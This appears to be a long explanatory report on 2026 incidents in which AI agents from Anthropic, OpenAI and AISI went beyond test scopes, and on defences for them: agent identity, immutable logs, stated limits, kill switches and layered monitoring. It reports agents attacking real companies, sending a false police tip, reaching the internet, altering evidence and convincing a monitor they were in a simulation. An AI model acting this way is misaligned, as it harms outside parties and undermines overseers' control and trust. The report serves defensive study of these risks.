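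Two experiments changed Anthropic's view. In one, researchers showed individual results from the PyPI run to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the events that led up to them. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. In the other, researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, but Mythos 5 stopped its attack only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

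A second monitor, used in Claude Code, checks each action before it happens. It would have blocked 66% of the actions by Mythos 5 and 55% of those by Claude Opus 4.7 (the model in the remaining incident), but only 7% of those by the internal research model. Anthropic suggests that the internal model's run looked unusually like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, which the monitor is instructed not to block. If so, an exemption for a legitimate activity also covered an illegitimate one, as the broad exemptions in SigmaHQ could.

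Anthropic's filters against hacking would have blocked all three incidents, but testers leave them off because they raise so many alarms. The instructions for this kind of test trigger the filters before the model has done anything wrong, so the filters can't show when an agent goes beyond the test.

The agents could also be mistaken about authorisation. Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because the company was reachable from the test network and had nearly the same name as the fictional target. When researchers asked whether it had permission, it said yes in 75% of trials. When they then asked who had given permission and whether that permission covered a real company's system, it answered every time that the permission did not.

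Researchers also replayed parts of this run with different information added:

| Added to the transcript | Replays in which Opus 4.7 acted against the company's system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | about 69% |
| A record showing that the company was real | about 67% |
| A notice on the system forbidding access | about 23% |
| A direct instruction that access was prohibited | 0% |

After the notice, most of the remaining actions only read information. A clear limit on this model's permission made far more difference than evidence that the company existed. This result comes from one model in one situation, and Mythos 5 behaved differently, but the result suggests that some agents can exceed their authority simply because nobody has stated where it ends.

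### The false police tip

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed more unintended actions by Claude during evaluations and internal use. Claude had, for example, submitted sensitive forms or worked around restrictions on data, sometimes on US government websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes these actions as much less severe than the earlier incidents, with minimal effect on the outside world.

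On 18 July, in a case that involved no hacking, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 generate and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

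The police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, a date given in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. By then 81 days had passed. Citing TechCrunch, Mitchell (2026) says in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* that Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip. If that is right, most of the delay was in noticing the tip rather than reporting it.

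A security tool would have had little reason to raise an alarm. Visitors are supposed to fill in that form, and Anthropic had asked the model to carry out tasks on web pages. The action was wrong because the information was false and the recipients were investigating a murder. A monitor could learn this only by reading the page and the model's answer.

### When knowing about authorisation helped

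The delays varied from days to months, and so did the effect of knowing that an agent was sanctioned.

| Case | What brought it to light | Delay | Effect of knowing that the agent was sanctioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 27 June | Scanning of its network | One day after agents took control of the service | Misled: staff let the run continue |
| Hugging Face | Several connected signals | Days | None: it did not know whose agents they were |
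| OpenAI, 20 July | An unrelated alert, then matching credentials | Nine days after the intrusion began | Helped: staff could stop the evaluation |
| AISI | Traffic through Tor | Up to three days | Helped: staff ended every run within an hour |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | A search prompted by OpenAI's announcement | Up to about three months | Probably misled: a sealed test seemed to carry little risk |
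| Anthropic, fourth incident | Transcripts collected for METR | About seven months | Probably misled, for the same reason |
| Anthropic, police tip | Anthropic's own discovery | More than two months | Unclear |

Knowing whose agent was responsible helped most after staff had decided that something was wrong. AISI knew which machines to isolate, while Hugging Face had to remove an intruder without knowing who could switch it off. At OpenAI in June, staff did harm by using this knowledge to decide whether anything was wrong. To decide that, they needed to know what the test allowed, such as which systems the agents could contact and whether the agents could communicate with one another.

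The outsiders who limited the damage neither had nor needed such information. The maintainer, PyPI's security checks and the police site's spam filter all assessed what they received, regardless of who had sent it. But they could protect only themselves. For example, PyPI could remove a package but could not stop the agent that had published it.

There may be other incidents that nobody has found. OpenAI discovered its part in the Hugging Face intrusion while investigating something else. Anthropic began looking only because of OpenAI's announcement, and it found its fourth incident while preparing files for an outside reviewer. AISI is now checking its past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

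## Giving each agent an identity of its own

In July 2026 Hugging Face needed only hours to reconstruct what an intruder had done on its systems, but it could not tell whose agents were responsible. Many security specialists now think each agent should have its own identity, meaning credentials that only it uses, so that people can tell its actions from those of its user and other agents. Organisations can already do much of this on systems they control, but it is harder on the open web, where nobody can make a hostile agent identify itself.

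### One request from start to finish

Suppose Maria works in a company's finance department and uses an agent to look up invoices. The company gives the agent its own account and a pair of cryptographic keys. The agent signs its requests with the private key, which it never shares, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures. The company also keeps a registry of its approved agents. The agent's entry lists its public key, the name of the person responsible for it, and its role, which is to read invoices but not pay them.

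One morning Maria asks the agent which invoices are overdue.

1. The company's identity service confirms that Maria has signed in and may use this agent. It issues a credential that names them both, covers reading invoices, and expires after ten minutes.
2. The agent signs a request for the overdue invoices and sends it to the accounting system with the credential.
3. The accounting system checks the signature with the agent's public key. If it is valid, the sender holds the agent's private key and nobody has altered the request on the way.
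4. The system checks that the agent is still in the registry, that its role and Maria's own rights both cover these invoices, and that the credential has not expired.
5. The system returns the invoices, and its log records that the agent read them on Maria's behalf.

The agent can do only what all three limits allow:

agent's rights = Maria's rights ∩ agent's role ∩ scope of the task

The symbol ∩ means "whatever is in both". Maria can pay invoices, but her agent can't, because its role doesn't include payment. If an administrator mistakenly adds payroll records to the role, the agent still can't read them unless Maria can.

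The agent may pass part of the job to a second agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, separates identity, which establishes who acts for whom, from delegation, which limits the authority one party passes to another. Some systems use cryptography to ensure that the second agent's credential never covers more than the first agent's. VERA, another system in the survey, deals with withdrawing permission. If Maria and a colleague use the same translation agent and Maria loses her permission, the translation agent keeps working for the colleague, whose authorisation does not depend on hers.

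### When an agent borrows its user's login

In *Back to the Future*, a NIST post about agent identity, Fisher and Galluzzo write that giving an agent a user's own password has quickly become a common way to connect it to data and services. They also warn about agents that run on a person's computer under that person's account, which has much the same effect.

If Maria's agent used her login, the accounting system would give it all her rights, including the right to pay invoices. The log would record only Maria's name, so if a payment went to the wrong supplier, an investigator could not tell from the log whether she or the agent had made it. Her denial would not prove that the agent had. To stop the agent, the company might have to suspend Maria's account, which would also keep her from working.

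People share logins mainly because it is convenient. One reader of the post, from a company that sells an alternative, called such shortcuts the fastest way to get an agent working on a Friday afternoon. Fisher and Galluzzo conclude that people will keep sharing passwords with consumer agents until the secure method is also easy.

### Keys, registries and expiry dates

The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies recommend giving each agent a distinct cryptographic identity with its own keys or certificates. Whenever an agent contacts another agent or a service, both sides should prove who they are. Organisations should keep a trusted registry that ties each identity to an authorised role, and refuse access to any agent or key not listed there.

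The agencies also advise organisations to compare the registry periodically with the agents running on their systems. This resembles cross-view detection, in which a difference between two listings is a sign that something is hidden. An unregistered agent that is running may be rogue, or an employee may have installed it without asking. A registered agent that no longer runs is a smaller problem, but its keys may still work for anyone who finds them.

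Keys are easier to steal when organisations leave them unchanged for long periods, share them between agents or protect them poorly. The agencies therefore recommend credentials that expire when the job ends. NIST adds that many common access keys and tokens work for whoever holds them, and that people often leave them readable in settings files and logs. Newer methods tie a token to a private key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

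Checking an agent only when it starts is also risky. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker takes over a third-party scheduling component that a customer-support agent uses. The agent relies on saved permission decisions, so the attacker can reach account-management functions that should have required a fresh check each time. The agencies recommend verifying identity and permission for every request, and banning agents from changing their own privileges.

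This advice applies established security practice to agents, and the guidance gives no measurements of how well it works for them.

### Separate agent accounts in Windows

*Securing AI agents on Windows* (Microsoft, October 2025) announced separate accounts for agents in Windows 11. An agent works under its own account in its own contained desktop session while the user does something else. One of Microsoft's stated goals is to let people observe an agent's actions and distinguish them from the user's. At its Ignite conference that November, Microsoft said administrators would be able to monitor agents with the account and event-log tools they already use for people.

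Microsoft's support page *Experimental Agentic Features* (last updated December 2025) describes agent accounts as a preview feature that is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, and it then applies to everyone who uses the computer. Agents can ask for access to six common folders, such as Documents and Downloads, and newer test versions let the user decide on access separately for each agent. Agents must not have more rights than the user who started them.

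According to the page, trying to shut down the computer during an agent's session may also trigger a Windows warning that "someone else is still using this PC". This side effect is a nuisance, but it shows that Windows treats the agent as a separate user.

A separate account makes an agent's actions easier to attribute but doesn't by itself limit them much, since the agent can still open any folder available to every user of the computer. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Execution Containers GA* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Microsoft made generally available a Windows 11 feature that isolates agents and limits their access.

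### Microsoft's registry and its sponsors

Microsoft offers organisations Entra Agent ID, now generally available, which gives agents identities in the same system that manages employees' accounts. According to Microsoft, administrators can set different access rules for agents that act on behalf of a user and agents that act alone.

Each agent can have a sponsor, a person or group responsible for it. Microsoft's *Sponsor group type requirements for agent identities* (2026) explains that an administrator should be able to find out quickly who is responsible for an agent, or which agents a given person is responsible for. When a sponsor leaves the organisation or changes jobs, the system can transfer the role automatically so that the agent is not left without one. But the new sponsor may know nothing about the agent, so an up-to-date registry does not guarantee that anyone is supervising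 the agent.

Microsoft (2026) reports that organisations registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, its service for managing agents, between May and November 2026. The company is also extending its agent identities to agents built on other platforms, including Amazon's, Google's, Anthropic's and OpenAI's, and expects to finish in December. Security teams can restrict a risky agent while its user keeps working, which they could not do if the two shared a login.

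The fifty million figure doesn't show what share of agents is registered. When Microsoft first previewed agent identities in 2025, it learned that few organisations knew how many agents they had. It now has a preview feature that searches managed computers for agents. Burgerhout (2026) explains in *Microsoft Ignite 2026* that a computer with an unapproved agent loses access to company data. Microsoft (2026) also announced a preview that extends temporary privileges to agents, so that they hold powerful rights only while they need them.

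### Signed requests on the open web

A website can't see its visitors' company registries. It usually recognises automated visitors by their internet addresses or user-agent strings. Anyone can copy a user-agent string, and many customers of a cloud company may share its internet addresses.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, is working on an alternative called Web Bot Auth. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe the current draft, which works in three steps:

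1. The agent's operator publishes its public keys at a web address it controls.
2. The agent signs each request and includes that address and an expiry time.
3. The website gets the keys from the address, or uses a saved copy, and checks the signature.

The website can then recognise later requests from the same operator, even from different internet addresses, and record, limit or block them. An agent built on Chrome's software can keep Chrome's user-agent string so that pages display correctly, and use the signature to distinguish itself from a person.

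The signature normally identifies the company that provides the agent. If a million people use the same shopping agent, their requests may all carry the same address, so a website could not tell one person's agent from another's. A company can use separate keys and addresses to distinguish its agents, but the draft does not cover users' identities or the authority users have delegated to their agents.

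The draft also has some security gaps. In its simplest form, a signature covers only the website's name, so someone who intercepts it can reuse it for any request to that site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours, and agents can also tie a signature to one page. Operators can remove a stolen key from their published list, but the key keeps working at each website until that site refreshes its saved copy of the list.

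According to *web-bot-auth*, a post on a personal blog, Cloudflare already verifies these signatures in its products and recommends that they expire after about a minute. The post gives April 2026 as the target for submitting the specifications for approval, but the protocol was still a working draft in September.

### What researchers and NIST have proposed

Researchers proposed identifiers for agents before most of these products existed. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Chan and colleagues, suggests an identifier that shows whether an AI agent is involved in an interaction and which one, and that could link to an "agent card" with more information about the system. Governments could also use totals based on these identifiers to see how widely people use agents in high-risk work.

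*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, its own identifier. The paper compares this to identifying a particular Boeing 747 as well as the model. An instance identifier would let an investigator tell apart two copies of the same agent working for different people, which a company-wide signature can't do. Chan and colleagues think identifiers are most justified where an AI system could have a large effect, for example when it makes payments or contacts real people.

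In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), South and colleagues concentrate on how a person gives an agent authority. They propose adding agent credentials to OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, two standards behind the "sign in with" buttons on websites. They distinguish local identifiers, which have meaning only within one organisation's systems, from global ones, which work anywhere on the internet. An organisation that can match the two could confirm to an outsider that an agent exists and is one of its own.

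NIST is considering how organisations could apply these ideas using existing standards. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) asks for comments on a possible demonstration project. Its questions include whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for a task, and how to limit an agent's rights when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. The candidate standards include OAuth and SPIFFE, which gives running software a cryptographic identity.

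The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST was still collecting comments in November, according to the project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NIST now writes "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI"). The project will begin with agents inside organisations and leave outside agents from untrusted sources for later. This order is sensible, but it postpones the cases in which a website's operators know least about a visitor.

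Much remains to be done in consumer products. The AI Agent Index found that six of its 30 agents imitate ordinary browsers, and others may send no label. It found no documented way in which Comet identifies itself to either people or websites.

### What a valid identity can't prove

According to Meunier and Major, a signature shows that someone with a key published at a certain address signed the message. It does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request. A company's own registry and credentials can provide some of this information, but each check still leaves some of it unknown.

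| Check | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The sender had the agent's key | Whether someone stole the key |
| Registry entry | The organisation approved the agent | Whether the agent is behaving as intended |
| Delegation credential | The user gave the agent certain rights | Whether the user wanted this action |
| Proof of unmodified code | The agent is running the expected program | Whether hostile text has misled it |

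The agencies recommend the last of these checks, which could catch an attacker who has replaced part of an agent's program. But an attacker can also hijack an agent by putting instructions in a document it reads. In that case the program stays the same, the keys are genuine, and the agent signs the harmful request itself. Better identification would not have stopped the payments in the agencies' purchasing-agent scenario.

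More specific authorisation could help. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which a user's signed permission applies to the contents of a particular transaction. An attacker who altered the purchase would need a new permission. The paper's own protocol also checks spending limits before issuing a single-use credential. If an agent with a limit of £5,000 tried to make ten payments of £1,000 at once, the system would set aside money for five and refuse the rest.

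A series of permitted actions can produce a result nobody wanted. An agent may have good reasons to read confidential files and to send emails, but not to email the files to a stranger. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a system called Bounded Agents that keeps a history of each session and rejects forbidden combinations of actions, though someone still has to decide which ones to forbid. Giving agents identities does not replace such limits. OpenAI's staff knew on 27 June whose agents were scanning the network and still let the run continue.

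### Agents that never register

A rogue agent has little reason to register. If it uses a stolen human login, the system treats it as an employee and doesn't apply the company's rule against unregistered agents. It can also get a new identity, because Web Bot Auth doesn't stop an operator from abandoning one web address and setting up another. Meunier and Major say Web Bot Auth is meant for honest visitors who want websites to recognise them.

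Registration can still help defenders find rogue agents by reducing the number of unidentified ones. Suppose 1,000 agents visit a service in a day and two are hostile. If none identify themselves, 0.2% of the unidentified agents are hostile. If 90% of the harmless agents identify themselves and the hostile ones do not, about 100 harmless agents remain unidentified, and the hostile share rises to about 2%. If 99% of the harmless agents identify themselves, it rises to about 17%.

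The calculation assumes that the service can tell unidentified agents from people. On most websites, unsigned requests come from people as well as software, and Meunier and Major warn that a missing signature is not evidence of evasion or even of automation. A service that deals only with agents can require an identifier from every visitor, but one that also serves people can't easily do so. Chan and colleagues recognise this difficulty in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) and suggest tests like CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to exclude bots, as a possible stopgap.

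The benefit would also shrink if defenders exempted identified agents from their detection rules, because an attacker could exploit that exemption like any other.

### Privacy, gatekeeping and discrimination

An identifier that makes an agent accountable can also make its user easier to track. If Maria's agent carried the same personal identifier everywhere, websites could combine their records of what she read and bought. Chan and colleagues add that attackers could use identifiers to target particular agents and their users.

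Meunier and Major accept that signing reduces anonymity. They advise against keys tied to individual people and prefer ones that represent a company or a role. With a company key, the outside website could learn only which company runs the agent, while the company keeps a private record linking the request to Maria. An investigator could ask the company for that record if something went wrong. Users would have to trust the company to protect the record, and a very small company's signature might identify a person anyway.

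Another concern is that large companies could decide whose agents may use the web. Meunier works for Cloudflare, which checks automated visitors for many websites, and Major works for Google. A new developer's agent might sign every request correctly and still be blocked by most websites because they don't recognise its address.

The protocol requires no approval from a central authority or prior agreement with a website. It may help small developers, since the usual alternative is to buy a dedicated block of internet addresses, which is slow and expensive. Another draft, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), proposes a public card on which an operator can state an agent's purpose and expected request rate. A website could use the card to judge an unfamiliar agent, but it would still need to watch what the agent did, because operators would write their own cards. Websites could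 also still rely on a few large companies' lists of approved agents.

The objection that labels allow discrimination is harder to answer. A website can use an honest label to turn an agent away, as Amazon wanted to do with Comet, while an agent that passes as a person gets in. People who have difficulty using websites themselves, such as some people with disabilities, could lose a useful assistant because it identified itself. Meunier and Major let each website decide how to treat signed and unsigned requests, so their protocol can't guarantee fair treatment. Laws or contracts would have to settle when a site may refuse an agent.

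Operators are more likely to identify their agents if they get something in return. Payments may be the easiest place to start, because a shop has to know whether a purchase is genuine and the agent needs the shop to accept the purchase. Visa already has a protocol for identifying agents to merchants, according to *Provable Authority*. A restaurant could give signed agents a reliable way to book tables while limiting how many requests each operator may send.

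## Keeping agents' actions visible and open to checking

Knowing whose agent is acting does not settle whether anyone authorised its actions. Six norms would make this easier to check:

- Every component of an agent appears in ordinary inventories, and the owner can remove it.
- The agent can't change the logs of its own activity.
- People state the task and its limits before the agent starts.
- An exemption covers a specific action for a limited time.
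- An alert that leads to an authorised agent stays open until someone checks that the action was authorised too.
- Operators can stop the agent quickly.

Published guidance supports the norms on logs, stated limits and stopping. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the six agencies behind the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, recommended all three on 20 August 2026, after that summer's incidents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, this advice is interim, pending formal guidance. The norms on inventories, exemptions and alerts are inferences from cases such as Comet's missing extensions, SigmaHQ's old exemptions and OpenAI's June alert.

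### Listing every component

The first norm is that a company lists each part of its product where people normally look for it, such as a browser's extensions panel or the list of Windows services, under the company's name and with an accurate description. Uninstalling the product removes every part. This norm extends the FTC's terms for Sony BMG to software in general. Comet's missing extensions and the Windows-like name of Absolute's service would both break it.

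An inventory that lists only programs would miss much of an AI agent. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an agent as a model connected to tools, outside data, memory and planning software, and warns that every component gives attackers another way in. A useful inventory would also include add-on skills, saved instructions, scheduled jobs and the accounts the agent can use. Deleting the main program removes only part of the agent if a scheduled job and a working login remain.

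The main drawback is that owners may remove something the agent needs, as Symantec feared with Norton's backups. A clear warning would prevent most of these mistakes. On a company's computers, the company should hold the right to remove components, because an intruder using an employee's account might otherwise remove the monitoring. Anti-theft software needs a similar restriction because the thief has the laptop. Absolute's locked setting is reasonable here, provided the owner can see that it is on.

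### Logs that the agent can't change

The NCSC advises organisations to keep transcripts of what an agent does, access logs, and records of network traffic from its environment. Staff should be able to analyse these records both almost immediately and later. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that organisations should also protect the logs and, where possible, make them immutable so that investigators can trust them.

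One way to keep an agent's actions visible is to send a record of each one to a separate server as it happens. The agent's account can add records there but can't alter or delete them. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a scenario in which an agent deletes firewall logs at an insider's request. The copies on the separate server would survive this.

Agents have altered evidence in practice, as one of AISI's did on GitHub. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid a shutdown. An agent's summary of its work may be useful to its user, but an investigator shouldn't treat it as a log.

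Even an accurate log can omit what an investigator needs, such as the source of the requests to the hijacked purchasing agent. A better log would link every action to the instructions and documents the agent had received. The link will sometimes be uncertain, because a model may read dozens of documents before it acts, and nobody can be sure which ones influenced it.

The NCSC also encourages organisations to make their agents' activity easy for outsiders to attribute. For example, an agent can use internet addresses that anyone can look up, or add identifying information to its messages. This might not have helped Hugging Face in July, because the intruding agents' traffic passed through public services. But it would have helped the maintainer whom AISI's agent tried to deceive, if AISI had added identifying information in a way the agent couldn't remove.

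### Stating the task in advance

The NCSC advises documenting which activities are inside and outside an agent's scope, including any "red lines" it must not cross. The agent's instructions should state its goal, the actions it may take, and when it should stop and ask a person. During a long task, the software may shorten the agent's record of earlier steps to save space, which can remove a limit stated at the start. Turner reports that organisations may therefore need to repeat critical instructions.

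A goal without limits can lead to harmful shortcuts. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which disables security updates to avoid restarts. This agent is following its instructions. If the organisation has also written down that updates must stay on, both the agent and anyone monitoring it can recognise the problem.

After its own incidents, Anthropic asked outside testers to state the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries in every prompt. It wants boundaries written as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims that there is no internet access. That claim was false in Anthropic's own tests, so a model that found a working connection had some reason to doubt that the systems it reached were real. An instruction still applies if the connection works, and Opus 4.7 always obeyed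 a direct prohibition in Anthropic's replays.

The NCSC warns against relying on instructions alone, because an agent may ignore or misread them. Technical controls should enforce the same limits where possible, for example by blocking any network connection that isn't on an approved list.

Somebody has to write these limits for every task, and people often can't predict what a task will require. The limits may be so narrow that the agent keeps stopping to ask, or so broad that almost anything it does will comply. An organisation can reduce the work by writing standard limits for common jobs and requiring approval for anything unusual. The agent shouldn't be able to edit its own limits, for the same reason it shouldn't be able to edit its logs.

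### Exemptions and open alerts

A narrow exemption specifies the agent, the action, where it may happen and the date permission ends. This avoids the problem with SigmaHQ's exemptions, which are broad and long-lived. The allowance for capture-the-flag exercises in Claude Code's monitor suggests that exemptions in AI monitors need the same care. Narrow exemptions take more work to maintain, and some harmless activity will raise alarms again when they expire.

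Under the rule on alerts, OpenAI's alert of 27 June would have stayed open until someone checked whether the test allowed agents to scan the network and exchange messages.

OpenAI has since adopted a similar approach for its most serious alerts. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive.

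How staff define "false positive" matters because they could use the term to dismiss a correct alert. Norton's users applied it to a folder that really was hidden, and a responder could make the same mistake with an agent that really is breaking its limits. OpenAI is writing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, which should make that mistake less likely.

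Human judgement can weaken the rule in other ways. Anthropic found that reviewers had wrongly dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments, so some of those environments stayed in use too long. By spring 2026, problems were appearing faster than staff could fix them. The company stopped changing its training environments for about a month to catch up and is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

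No organisation could investigate every alert this thoroughly. At 30 minutes each, the roughly 73,000 AI-related alerts in Fishbein's data would take 36,500 hours, or about 20 people working full time for a year. Nearly all of that time would be spent on false alarms. Software can close many routine alerts by checking the action against the agent's stated limits. People can then focus on actions outside those limits and on serious ones, such as reading stored passwords.

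### A script in the startup folder

The following imaginary case resembles the startup script that Sophos blocked, but here the analyst has better records.

Daniel, a developer, asks a coding agent to fix a program that converts sales reports. The recorded task allows the agent to edit files in the project's folder, run tests and download approved packages. A company-wide rule requires agents to get approval before they make anything start automatically. At 14:10, a detection rule blocks the agent from putting a script in the startup folder.

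1. The analyst checks the agent's identity, which matches the registry entry for Daniel's agent. The analyst now knows whom to call and which agent to pause, but keeps the alert open.
2. The analyst compares the action with the recorded task. The task doesn't cover startup scripts, and nobody has approved one.
3. The analyst reads the log on the separate server to find out what happened before 14:10.

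| What the log shows | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| At 14:06 Daniel asked for the converter to start at login | A reasonable request without the required approval | Inspect the script, then approve or refuse it |
| Nobody asked, and the agent added the script after the converter kept closing | The agent exceeded its limits | Delete the script, restate the limit and look for other unrequested changes |
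| The agent had just read a downloaded file containing instructions to install the script | Someone tried to hijack the agent | Isolate the laptop, replace its credentials and look for the file elsewhere |

Daniel could truthfully deny knowing about the script in both of the last two cases, and the agent's own explanation might be wrong. The analyst can use the log to tell the two cases apart, though some doubt might remain, for instance if the agent had read the hostile file an hour earlier and done other work since. The analyst would then have good reason to assume the worse explanation until someone had examined the script.

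If the company approves Daniel's request, it can exempt that exact script, identified by its hash, on that laptop until the project ends. A changed script would have a different hash and raise a new alert. The exemption would not let the agent add any other startup program.

### Stopping an agent quickly

In the post that Turner quotes, the NCSC advises that "you should always be able to 'pull the plug'". Closing a program may not be enough, because an agent's model often runs on servers far from the computer where the agent acts, and the agent may have started other agents. Cutting off access to the model stops them all from choosing further steps. Blocking their network access also limits commands that are already running.

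In September 2026, an OpenAI agent reached the internet from a training environment. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. US lawmakers were already pushing for AI "kill switches", according to Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026).

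In November OpenAI announced a central system for stopping models in its research. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how it works:

1. A monitoring system sends Control Room the identifier of the job to stop.
2. When the job next asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
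3. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses the request.

The stop can take up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores earlier permission checks and may rely on an old one. OpenAI wants to make it instant. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests that depend on it, so an agent would gain nothing by disabling it. But an ordinary fault could also halt every research job on OpenAI's most advanced models, all of which the system now covers.

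Thirty-five seconds is a great improvement on two and a half hours, but it covers only the last step. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting a problem, and they may take another 30 minutes to rule out a false positive. Even if everything works as planned, an agent could keep running for about an hour after detection. OpenAI has removed the human decision in one important case. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from Japan, reports that training jobs now stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

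Stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done, such as sending an email or putting a malicious package on other people's computers. For actions like these, requiring approval beforehand is safer than relying on a fast stop.

The NCSC also suggests running early experiments during office hours, when more people are watching, and moving to nights and weekends only after the controls have proved effective. The intrusion at Hugging Face began on a Saturday. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the September escape also happened on a weekend.

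### Real-time monitoring after the 2026 incidents

Before July, OpenAI monitored its internal coding agents more closely than its research work. It now requires monitoring for all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) in which its more capable models use tools. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers of monitoring before a person responds. The first is a set of probes, small detectors that examine the model's internal activity as it generates each word or part of a word. When a probe finds something suspicious, more powerful and expensive AI systems examine the agent's actions, its reasoning and the sequence of events.

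OpenAI replayed the July incident and says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In early experiments, a second safeguard, which reviews certain actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run OpenAI tested.

These results concern an incident that OpenAI had already studied, so they don't show how well the safeguards would detect an unfamiliar one. An earlier warning helps only if people act on it, and OpenAI received its first alert two weeks before the intrusion at Hugging Face. The September escape is a harder test because it happened after OpenAI had strengthened its security. Monitoring worked reasonably quickly that time, but containment and the automatic shutdown failed.

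OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* later proposed that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. It compares this documentation with the evidence-based safety arguments used in other high-risk industries, but accepts that AI will be harder to assess as rigorously as aviation or nuclear power. The proposal applies the idea of stating limits in advance to a whole training run.

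Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on the test environment being configured correctly. It built a classifier that automatically looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. Outsiders can't judge the classifier without knowing how many attempts it catches and how often it interrupts harmless work. Anthropic also searched transcripts from recent internal tests and found no escapes from its own isolated environments, though models had made use of several configuration mistakes.

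AISI is introducing real-time monitoring that can flag or block actions outside a test's scope. Its staff must now justify giving agents internet access in cyber tests, where access used to be the default. AISI and Anthropic also want testers to confirm that each task has a legitimate solution. An agent with a solvable task has less reason to look for a way around the rules, so there should be fewer violations for the monitoring to catch.

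### Log volume and staff privacy

Detailed logs soon become too large for people to read. Anthropic's search of old transcripts and OpenAI's layered monitoring both deal with this by checking everything with a method that uses little computing power, then running a more intensive check on the few cases that look suspicious. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring still uses about 20% as much computing power as the model work it covers, although this varies a lot between jobs.

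Anything the first layer misses never reaches the later ones, so organisations benefit from keeping the full records for some time. They can then search those records again when they learn of a new kind of problem. Anthropic found its January incident in August only because it still had the transcripts.

Keeping complete logs is harder to defend when they contain employees' private information. An agent that sorts someone's email may leave copies of messages about medical appointments or complaints about a manager in its transcripts. The NCSC advises security teams to treat an agent's activity much like a user's, so some of these records will reach the people who investigate incidents. Employers could also be tempted to use the records to judge how hard people work.

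A separate account for each agent would help, because the organisation could log the agent's actions in detail without recording everything the employee does. It could keep a basic record of every action but let staff open the full content only when an alert justifies it. It could also log who opens the content and set a fixed date for deleting it. Employees should know about these arrangements before they use an agent.

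This compromise will miss some misconduct. For example, the basic record of Claude's false police tip would have shown only that the agent submitted a form. Automated monitors could read the full content and show people only the suspicious parts. This would not fully resolve the privacy concern, since software would still be reading the employee's messages.

### Monitors that an agent can persuade

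A monitor may accept an agent's mistaken or misleading account of its own behaviour. Anthropic's monitor did this when Mythos 5 wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic now tells outside testers to give the monitor the scope of the exercise. If that scope forbids publishing software on public sites, the monitor can check the agent's actions against that rule, whatever the agent has written about simulations.

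OpenAI's probes provide further evidence because they examine the model's internal activity as well as its words. OpenAI is also adding tripwires based on deception. A tripwire might be a false password that no legitimate task requires. If an agent tries to use it, staff have good reason to investigate, even when the agent explains itself convincingly.

Developers also have to be careful when using monitors in training, because a model that is penalised whenever a monitor flags its behaviour may learn to hide that behaviour instead of stopping it. Anthropic adapted its classifier to reduce this risk before using it in training. The company also found that it had accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because this might teach them to conceal what they are really doing.

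### Whether visible safeguards help attackers

Someone who knows how a safeguard works can look for ways around it, as malware authors did with RootkitRevealer. AI agents may do the same without any hostile person involved. The NCSC warns that they could find and exploit weaknesses in the controls around them.

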